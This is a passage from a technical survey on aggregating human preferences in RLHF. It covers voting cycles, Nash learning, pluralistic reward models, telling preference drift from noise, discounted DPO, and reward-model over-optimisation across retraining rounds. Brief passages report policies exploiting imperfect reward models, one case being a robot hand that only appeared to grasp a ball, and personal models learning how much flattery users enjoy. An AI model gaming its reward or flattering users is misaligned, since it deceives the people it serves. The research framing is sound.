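*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can reproduce a majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles. In a cycle, for example, most raters prefer answer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The paper also studies raters whose rankings come from a random process in which some answers may be more popular than others. With at least three such raters, a cycle becomes almost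 certain as the number of answers grows. Real people's rankings are not random in this way because people share reasons for liking an answer. The proof therefore does not show how often cycles occur in practice. A cycle among poor answers would also do little harm.

### Learning a Nash equilibrium

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids the cycle by aiming for a mix of answers. It replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the answer that more people prefer. Training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

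$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no alternative beats it on average. In the example with three groups, it gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mix, A ties with itself, wins two thirds of the vote against B and wins one third against C, so it averages one half, as do B and C. If the policy instead gave A half the time and the others a quarter each, C would beat it with 54% of the vote. Halpern and colleagues report that with the usual KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, so a learner has a stable target even when the majority's preferences are circular.

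This stability has drawbacks. People who ask the same question get different answers, and each person in the example gets their last choice a third of the time. Training is also less direct, because the policy has to compete against versions of itself instead of maximising a fixed score.

The mix gives minorities limited protection. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the policy mixes answers only if no answer wins a majority against every other answer. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C, so the policy always gives A, although 40% of people rank it last. It would do the same if A won each comparison with only 51%. The advantage over the Borda count is that the policy still gives A if C is removed.

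Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by how much average welfare each can lose. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with gaps in utility multiplied by a number $s$ that measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At $s=10$, someone picks an answer that is better by 0.2 about 88% of the time. A method's *distortion* is

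$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}.$$

A method with a distortion of 1 would deliver all the achievable welfare. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $s/2$, because comparisons reveal too little about how strongly people feel. Nash learning achieves this minimum. Ordinary RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and at most a constant times $s^2$. By these formulas, at $s=10$ Nash learning could deliver as little as a fifth of the achievable welfare, and RLHF a tenth or less.

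The difference grows when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $s$, and it has no upper limit if the developer does not choose the two answers in each pair independently. DPO fares the same as RLHF in this analysis. These results favour Nash learning, but they apply to the worst-case population, and a method with a worse guarantee might still do better with real users.

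### Choosing a rule

In the example with a 60% and a 40% group, the answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | What people get |
|---|---|
| One reward model, all three answers compared | B |
| One reward model, C left out | A |
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
| Nash equilibrium | A |
| A random rater decides each time | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Protect the worse-off group | A a third of the time, B two thirds |
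| A separate model for each group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |

The first six rows ignore the KL penalty. The row on the worse-off group assumes that a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0.

**A single average reward model** takes little compute, uses every comparison and works well where people largely agree. One of its faults is that it gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% group claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the Borda totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so the group's favourite, A, would win. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but organised users of a public chatbot might.

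**A separate model for each group or person** can often avoid compromise when an answer affects only the person who asked. A user who likes brief answers can have them while another gets detail. But each person provides little data. A typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and a typical Community Alignment annotator made 67. Even if every comparison concerned length, the standard error of an estimated 1.10-point gap would be about 0.53 for the PRISM participant and 0.28 for the Community Alignment annotator.

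Most methods therefore share what they learn across people. A common approach, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, fits a few basic scoring functions $r_k$ to everyone's data and gives each user $u$ their own weights:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y).$$

A new user then needs only enough comparisons to estimate the weights. Training a separate policy for each person would still be expensive, but *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that a shared policy can write several answers and the personal reward model can pick one. Many data sets do not record who made each judgment, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to infer personal preferences without that information.

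Personalization has had modest results so far. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user, and finds that leading models have difficulty picking the better match. A personal model that succeeded could learn exactly how much flattery each user enjoys, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it could narrow the information people see. Personal models also cannot settle a decision that affects several people at once, such as who receives a kidney.

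**Protecting the worst-off.** A developer can instead maximise the welfare of whichever group does worst. In the example, the mix of A and B gives each group 1.33 points on average, while always giving B leaves the larger group with 1 point and the smaller with 2. Choosing the mix lowers average welfare only slightly, from 1.40 points to 1.33. But the rule ignores group size, so a group of 1% would have as much influence as one of 40%.

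Wojtowicz and colleagues test a softer version, which maximises average welfare as long as nobody falls below a chosen floor. This is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the Community Alignment data, some annotators did worse than they would have with random answers, both under ordinary RLHF and under a rule that maximised average welfare. The floor prevented this, but raising it lowered average welfare, mainly because of a few annotators with unusual preferences. A floor seems most defensible where a bad answer does real harm, since otherwise a few people's tastes can restrict everyone else.

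**Predicting the spread of opinion.** Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Comparisons can reveal this range because a divisive answer wins about half the time against both strong and weak answers, while a mediocre one beats weak answers and loses to strong ones. They tested the method on Anthropic data in which some raters had been told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without being given the raters' instructions.

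Developers can also use the spread to make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. That fell to 13% for a version that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Caution suits this case because one side of the disagreement concerned safety. On a political question, the same approach would penalise any answer that divides people, however well reasoned. Developers can use the spread to find where raters disagree, but they still have to decide how to handle each disagreement.

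**Explicit voting rules.** A developer can also explicitly choose a voting rule for the properties it guarantees. If a randomly chosen rater decides each question, raters have no reason to lie, because a rater's answer matters only when that rater is chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can approximately imitate this lottery. In the worst case, when a majority with weak preferences outweighs a minority with strong ones, this approach loses nearly all the achievable welfare, but the losses in their four data sets were limited.

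Other rules aim for fair representation. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) consider six language models that 60% of users rank from *a* to *f* and 40% rank in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* at the top, so users in the 40% who try only the top three see only their three least favourite models. The paper proposes that at most $1/k$ of users should prefer any given model outside the top $k$ to every model in it. This leaderboard breaks that rule, because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three and the limit is one third. Checking the rule requires several comparisons from each user, because the same pooled results can come from a population in which everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, which would satisfy it.

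No rule for combining raters' preferences has every property one might want. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem to RLHF. The theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences, and its ranking of A and B never depends on how people rank C, it must always follow one particular person. The Borda count avoids this result by letting the ranking of A and B depend on C, majority voting by allowing cycles, and Nash learning by producing a mix of answers instead of a ranking.

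Reward models can fail even the easiest of these conditions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A, because its weights must also fit all the other comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a voting rule that researchers adapted to prevent this.

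Arrow's theorem affects what convergence can mean for a group, though it does not make all rules equally bad. Two developers could collect unlimited data from the same people, apply different rules and settle on opposite rankings of A and B without either making a statistical error. Whether an estimate has reached the truth is a clear question for one person with fixed preferences, but for a group, someone first has to choose how to combine its members' preferences.

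## Telling a change of mind from noise

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. If a user picks the brief answer in March and the detailed one in April, they may have changed their mind, or they may have misread a sentence one day. A learner should trust the newer judgment in the first case and average the two in the second, but the data contain the same two conflicting judgments in both cases.

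### Asking the same question again

The most detailed evidence comes from choices between imaginary kidney patients. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

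Every session included the same six pairs, each shown twice. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest pairs, while the features were split four to four in the two hardest. On average, participants departed from their own more frequent choice for a pair in 6% to 20% of their answers, and did so more often on the harder pairs.

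This measure makes people look more consistent than a simple repeat test would. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives conflicting answers to two presentations of the same pair 32% of the time ($2\times0.8\times0.2$). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the same 32% rate when it repeated comparisons of chatbot answers. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

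An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain the reversals. The researchers invited people to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on three contested pairs, and 1% of the time or less on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. They took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), so haste does not seem to be the cause. Misclicks do not seem to be the cause either, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

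People wavered most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this, because it gives two options with equal scores the same chance of being chosen. A person can therefore reverse an answer many times while their preferences stay the same.

### Do people change how they decide?

Six repeated pairs are too few to show much about how someone weighs the features, so both teams also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others.

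Much of that disagreement arises because 60 pairs are too few to fit a model precisely. When the researchers simulated a person who followed fixed rules without error, models of that person's sessions still agreed only about 88% of the time. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that participants changed how they decided. This doesn't follow, because a real person with fixed priorities still chooses more or less at random on close pairs, and the simulated person never did. A fairer test would simulate someone with fixed priorities who wavers as often as the real participants do.

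Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change. In their data, models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (rank correlation −0.12). Noise at a constant rate can't produce this pattern, because it would reduce agreement equally at any interval. But the correlation is weak, and the data cover only days.

They also divided participants into four groups, by whether each person's repeated answers and fitted models were more or less stable than the median.

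| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex model |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

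The sizes of these groups don't show how common instability is, because a split at the median labels about half of any sample unstable. But the choices of people who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than those of people who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher when the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and 5 points higher when they trained a single language model on everyone's choices.

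Higher error alone does not show drift, because random choices are hard to predict even when preferences stay the same. But for the least stable group, the error also grew with the number of choices since training, as it would if preferences were drifting. This growth was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

### Separating drift from noise

Repeating a question within a session provides a measure of noise, because a person's preferences have little time to change in between. Suppose that two answers to the same question conflict 12% of the time within a session and 16% of the time between sessions. (These numbers are invented. The stability score that Keswani and colleagues use pools both kinds of repeat.) Only the extra 4 points can be drift. If a preference has a chance $\delta$ of reversing between sessions, the conflict rate is

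$$0.12\,(1-\delta)+0.88\,\delta=0.12+0.76\,\delta,$$

because noise sometimes hides a real reversal. A rate of 16% then means that about 5% of preferences reversed. A developer who treated every conflict between sessions as a change of mind would overestimate the amount of change threefold.

Even those 4 points may not be lasting change. Someone in a bad mood for an afternoon would answer consistently within that session and differently in the next. Later sessions can separate the two explanations, because moods come and go while lasting changes accumulate:

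| Explanation | Same session | Next session | Two sessions later | Four sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Noise and moods | 12% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Noise and lasting change | 12% | 16% | 20% | 26% |

Such a comparison needs about 600 pairs of answers of each kind for a difference between 12% and 16% to be twice its standard error. The participants in the kidney study supplied roughly 10,000 pairs within sessions, but no individual supplied more than 30. Researchers can therefore detect drift in a population even when they have too little data to detect it in any one member. Detecting drift is harder for an assistant that learns from a single user, because it has only that person's answers.

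### Stability over years

Sociologists use the same reasoning over longer periods. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses data from people who answered the long-running US General Social Survey three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If their answers fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

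Vaisey and Kiley fitted both kinds of model to 536 sets of answers. The model in which people's views are settled fitted better in 71% of cases, and the model in which they change lastingly fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. The clearest exceptions to the settled pattern were behaviours, such as keeping a gun at home or going to bars. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone's answer changes, researchers should assume by default that the change is temporary. However, their method doesn't show how many people changed, and a question can be classed as showing lasting change even if only a small group did.

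Personal values show a similar pattern. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed 1,599 people in the Netherlands seven times from 2008 to 2020, asking how important they found values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The rank correlation between one survey and the next averaged 0.53, and the correlation over the full 12 years was 0.44. If lasting change were the only reason the first figure fell below 1, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.02 ($0.53^6$) over the six intervals.

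Most of the shortfall in correlation between surveys must therefore be noise or temporary fluctuation. If noise is constant and real change happens at a steady rate, these two correlations imply that people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020 correlated at about 0.8. This estimate is rough and doesn't show differences by age. The 12-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.47 for Baby Boomers.

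*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes the conclusion that lasting change in adults is rare, arguing that it comes from short panels and conflicts with evidence of change after major life transitions. Long panels are scarce. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach to adults' values.

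An assistant mostly needs to know about narrower preferences, such as food, daily routines and ways of working, which probably change faster. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench*. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people also rate inconsistently when nothing has happened to them.

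Li and colleagues used these rates to simulate users who talk to an assistant for six months. A simulated user might mention becoming a chief executive without saying that they now want direct advice instead of open-ended discussion. All 25 language models tested were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and their mistakes favoured the outdated preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right answer out of five 52.8% of the time, on questions the researchers had selected for difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points. The models had access to the old preference but failed to infer from the event that it no longer applied.

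### Sliding windows and discounts

A developer who expects drift can give old judgments less influence. The simplest method is a *sliding window*, which trains only on judgments from, say, the last nine months and drops everything older. The alternative is a *discount*, which reduces the weight of each judgment gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount to DPO and call the result NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO. A judgment that is $t$ periods old gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so the loss becomes

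$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \gamma^{t_i}\log\sigma(\Delta_i),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap that the policy assigns between the chosen and rejected answers. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=0.95$, the weights $1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-0.95)=20$, so the method has a memory of about 20 periods. Older judgments still count a little, and one that is exactly 20 periods old has a weight of 0.36.

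A short memory lets the estimate follow a change sooner but bases it on less data. The user who preferred brief answers three times in four has started a course and now prefers detail seven times in ten. Suppose this user made ten comparisons a month for ten months before the change and continues at the same rate. The table shows how long the estimate takes, on average, to favour detailed answers, and how large its standard error is once the old preference no longer affects it.

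| Method | Months until the estimate favours detail | Later standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments equally | 13 | keeps shrinking |
| Discount, $\gamma=0.95$ | 8 | 0.11 |
| Discount, $\gamma=0.8$ | 4 | 0.23 |
| Discount, $\gamma=0.5$ | 2 | 0.40 |
| Window of nine months | 6 | 0.23 |

The new gap is −0.85 points, so with a standard error of 0.40 the estimate will sometimes come close to zero by chance, and the assistant's style will fluctuate even though the user's preference has stopped changing. The nine-month window is as precise as a discount of 0.8 but takes two months longer to switch to the new preference. Its advantage is that after nine months it contains none of the old judgments, which a discount never removes completely.

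The best compromise depends on how fast preferences move. For policies that score answers by a weighted sum of $d$ features, Son and colleagues split the error into a *learning* part, which comes from having too little data, and a *tracking* part, which comes from judgments that people made under older preferences. They recommend

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}},$$

where $T$ is the number of periods and $B$ is an upper limit on the total distance that the true weights travel. If $B$ is four times as large, the memory should be half as long. With this choice, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to $d\sqrt{B}/n^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic terms, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving that limit takes 16 times the data, compared with four times under the square-root rule for fixed preferences.

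If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the formula's limit on the shortfall rises instead of falling. Collecting data over a longer period then no longer guarantees an accurate estimate, so the developer needs more judgments per period.

Discounting has another drawback that the formula doesn't include, which is that it reduces the weight of every old judgment, even on subjects where the user hasn't changed their mind. If the user last compared answers about taxes two years ago, a monthly discount of 0.8 leaves those comparisons with less than 1% of their original weight, though they may still be right. By choosing to discount, the developer causes a loss similar to the forgetting that methods such as COPR try to prevent.

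### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO only on preferences they had deliberately changed. In a small simulation with 100 periods, the true weights stayed fixed for the first third, rotated to new values during the second and stayed fixed for the final third. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. Training on a window that covered exactly the final third eventually did as well as NS-DPO but took more steps. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting judgments.

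The other tests used a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one, the labels gradually shifted from the survey opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, while methods without a discount reached about 55%. Adding the date to each question so that the model could learn the trend made little difference.

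In another test, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the later labels. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when the two reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of the training pairs. It also did no better than NS-DPO when there was no switch, so the discount seems to do little harm where data are plentiful.

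These results show that discounting works when drift is large, lasting and in one direction, but not how well it works with real people. None of the simulations included moods, and a model that heavily discounts older feedback would adjust to a mood as readily as to a real change of mind. In one set of tests, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. Each simulation also had thousands of comparisons, far more than one user provides.

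### Which changes to follow

Discounting older judgments makes a system follow every lasting change, whatever caused it. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow only *legitimate* changes, such as those that come from reflection or new information, and ignore *arbitrary* ones that come from fatigue, wandering attention or bias. They suggest giving recent judgments more weight to handle legitimate changes, and using methods that tolerate noisy labels, such as rDPO, to handle arbitrary ones. These remedies have opposite effects on the same run of surprising recent choices, since the first increases the choices' influence and the second reduces it.

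Their participants' answers show how hard it is to decide between the two. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should learn from their early sessions, when they still considered everything on the screen. Or they may have worked out with practice what mattered most to them, in which case it should learn from the later sessions.

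One piece of evidence weakly suggests fatigue. After the fifth session, people in these groups said more features mattered to them than their choices reflected, so they may have stopped using some features they still considered important. But people also like to give respectable reasons, and may name features that never influenced them.

Observing more choices would not distinguish a loss of attention from a weaker preference, because in Xing's model both can change someone's choices in exactly the same way. Repeating the questions can show whether a change lasts, but either change could last.

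A lasting change is not always legitimate, since a person can acquire a permanent habit without reflecting on it, or adopt a taste because the assistant steered them towards it. Some temporary changes also deserve respect. If a user is tired and wants a short answer tonight, the assistant should give one without concluding that the user has lost interest in detail. It could keep two estimates of the user's preferences, a short-term one for the current conversation and a long-term one for everything else. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a similar task, in which an assistant must decide whether to treat a new preference as lasting, keep it as tentative, give it less weight or ignore it.

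How much a passing mood should count also depends on who bears the consequences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that it matters little if someone wavers between a candy bar and fruit, but that a temporary whim should not determine who receives a kidney. The choice matters to the patients even if the person making it is truly indifferent between them and so picks a different one each day.

A developer needs more than people's choices to find out why a judgment changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons and pointing out where their answers conflict. A participant might reply that they were tired when they gave one of the answers, or that they now think years on the waiting list matter more than they first assumed. Asking again after a rest would help check whether tiredness explains the change.

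Even when the reason for a change is known, it can be hard to tell whether the change is legitimate or arbitrary. For example, a participant might stop holding a patient's past crimes against them after reading a false statistic. The participant has reflected on new information, so the change is legitimate by the simple definition, but they would probably reverse it if they knew the statistic was false. A system that follows what people would think if they were better informed has to decide which facts they are missing, so it relies on its own judgment as well as theirs.

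## Retraining in rounds: experiments where the true preferences are known

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad target for training, because training changes the answers the reward model has to score. To study this, researchers replace the human rater with a known scoring function, which lets them measure the true score of every answer. Because this function is consistent and never changes, if retraining fails to converge, the cause cannot be preference drift or the voting cycles that arise when raters disagree.

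### Why a good estimate stops working

Suppose a user's true score for an answer depends only on its length $\ell$ in sentences, and ten sentences is ideal:

$$U(\ell)=-\frac{(\ell-10)^2}{20}.$$

The assistant currently writes about two sentences, so the user compares answers of one and three sentences and picks the longer one 83% of the time. The reward model in this example can only fit a straight line, and it learns a slope of 0.8 points per sentence, which predicts the user's choices perfectly. But a policy trained on this reward model will write ever longer answers. The answers improve up to ten sentences and then get worse. Beyond 18 sentences, they are worse than the original two-sentence answers, although the reward model's score is still rising.

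More comparisons of the same kind would only measure the slope more precisely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general. With unlimited comparisons of the original policy's answers, training finds the reward model that is most accurate on those answers. If some setting of the model matched people's preferences exactly, it would also be the most accurate on any later policy's answers. A misspecified model has no such setting, so the best reward model for the original policy is usually not the best one for the current policy. The process may then never reach the best policy, however much data and training it gets.

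A reward model that could fit a curve would avoid the problem in the length example, because enough comparisons of one-, two- and three-sentence answers would let it locate the peak at ten sentences. Real reward models can fit far more than a straight line, but the preferences they have to learn are also far more complicated than the single curve in this example.

### How far a policy can go on one reward model

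The standard measurements come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models and tracked the true score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

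$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the true score rises to 1.8 points at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 150. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which raises the peak and delays the decline.

More comparisons also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 work gives no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the true score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not change it.

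Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true score plus independent noise, both following a bell curve, and the noise has a third of the variance of the true score. Each extra point from the reward model then corresponds to 0.75 extra true points on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the reward model's score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

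In these experiments, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO follow the same formula when GPT-4's judgments serve as the true score.

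Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by $b\,d\log k$ more than it would in a single round. Four rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would gain four times as much as one. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues called for experiments to check it.

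Real raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The simulated rater leaves out this source of over-optimisation, and an experiment that treats the labels as the truth cannot detect it.

### Reusing old comparisons

New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model with the old ones. They give each pair a weight according to how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to produce it than the original policy $\pi_1$:

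$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If detailed answers have risen from 50% to 75% of the outputs, a pair of detailed answers gets a weight of 2.25, a mixed pair 0.75 and a pair of brief answers 0.25. Training the reward model then emphasizes the kinds of answers the policy now gives. The method works badly when the policy has changed a lot, because a few rare pairs receive most of the total weight.

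In tests on summarising posts, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the rater, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages of this method, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. But the reweighting may not explain most of this gain, because the method also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate comparison with one run each, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference policy alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To limit random variation, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks a ratio of a million to 1.014, so the reward model's training can hardly have emphasised the new answers.

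### When retraining settles

Collecting new comparisons in each round solves the problem of unfamiliar answers but creates a feedback loop, because the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy produces the answers on which the next reward model trains. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies loops of this kind, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. In its example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges higher interest, which makes default more likely.

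They prove that repeated retraining approaches a single fixed point if

$$\rho=\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{m}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. After each round, the distance to the fixed point is at most $\rho$ times what it was before. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

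The length example shows both outcomes. Suppose training penalizes an answer of $\ell$ sentences by $\frac{k}{2}(\ell-2)^2$. A reward model with slope $w$ then leads the policy to write $2+w/k$ sentences. The user compares answers slightly shorter and longer than that, and the reward model fits a new slope to these choices alone. Each round multiplies the policy's distance from the fixed point by $0.1/k$ and moves the policy to the other side, so the length converges when $k>0.1$ and diverges when $k<0.1$.

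| Round | Length with a strong penalty ($k=0.2$) | Length with a weak penalty ($k=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Eventually | 4.67 | keeps alternating |

With the weak penalty, the policy reaches the ideal length of ten sentences after one round. But at that length the user has no preference between slightly shorter and slightly longer answers, so the new slope is zero and the penalty pulls the policy back to two sentences. With the strong penalty, the policy settles at less than half the length the user wants.

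A fixed point need not be the best point, even without a penalty. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of an event affects the chance that it happens. The real chance is 70% after a forecast of 50%, and it rises by one point for every four points added to the forecast. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, then to 75%, and eventually to 76.7%, where it matches the real chance. A forecast of 90% would be ten points too high, since the real chance would then be 80%. Yet its average squared error would be 0.170, lower than the 0.179 at the fixed point, because the higher forecast makes the event easier to predict.

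"Best" in this theory means the lowest prediction error, which is not the same as the best result for people. A reward model could get a low error by leading the policy to answers that are easy to judge. So researchers have to measure the true score of the policy's answers separately, even when retraining has settled and the reward model is accurate.

The conditions for convergence probably fail for language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so there is generally no useful limit $\varepsilon$ on this sensitivity. Neural networks also lack the required curvature, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without it under different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. *The Stability of Online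 Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes known cases in which retraining diverges when a condition fails. Retraining may still converge in practice, because a failed condition only removes the guarantee.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on it for 6,000 steps. The researchers measured the true score on 2,000 other instructions and repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds. They varied three design choices:

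| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to use | Latest; average score of all so far; lowest score of all so far; average of their parameters | Little difference between small models |
| Where the policy starts | Original policy; latest policy; a blend | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

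Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive true score at that divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models had used. The gap between the reward model's average score and the average true score narrowed from round to round, but gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. At high KL divergence, the spread of the reward model's scores still moved away from the spread of true scores in every round.

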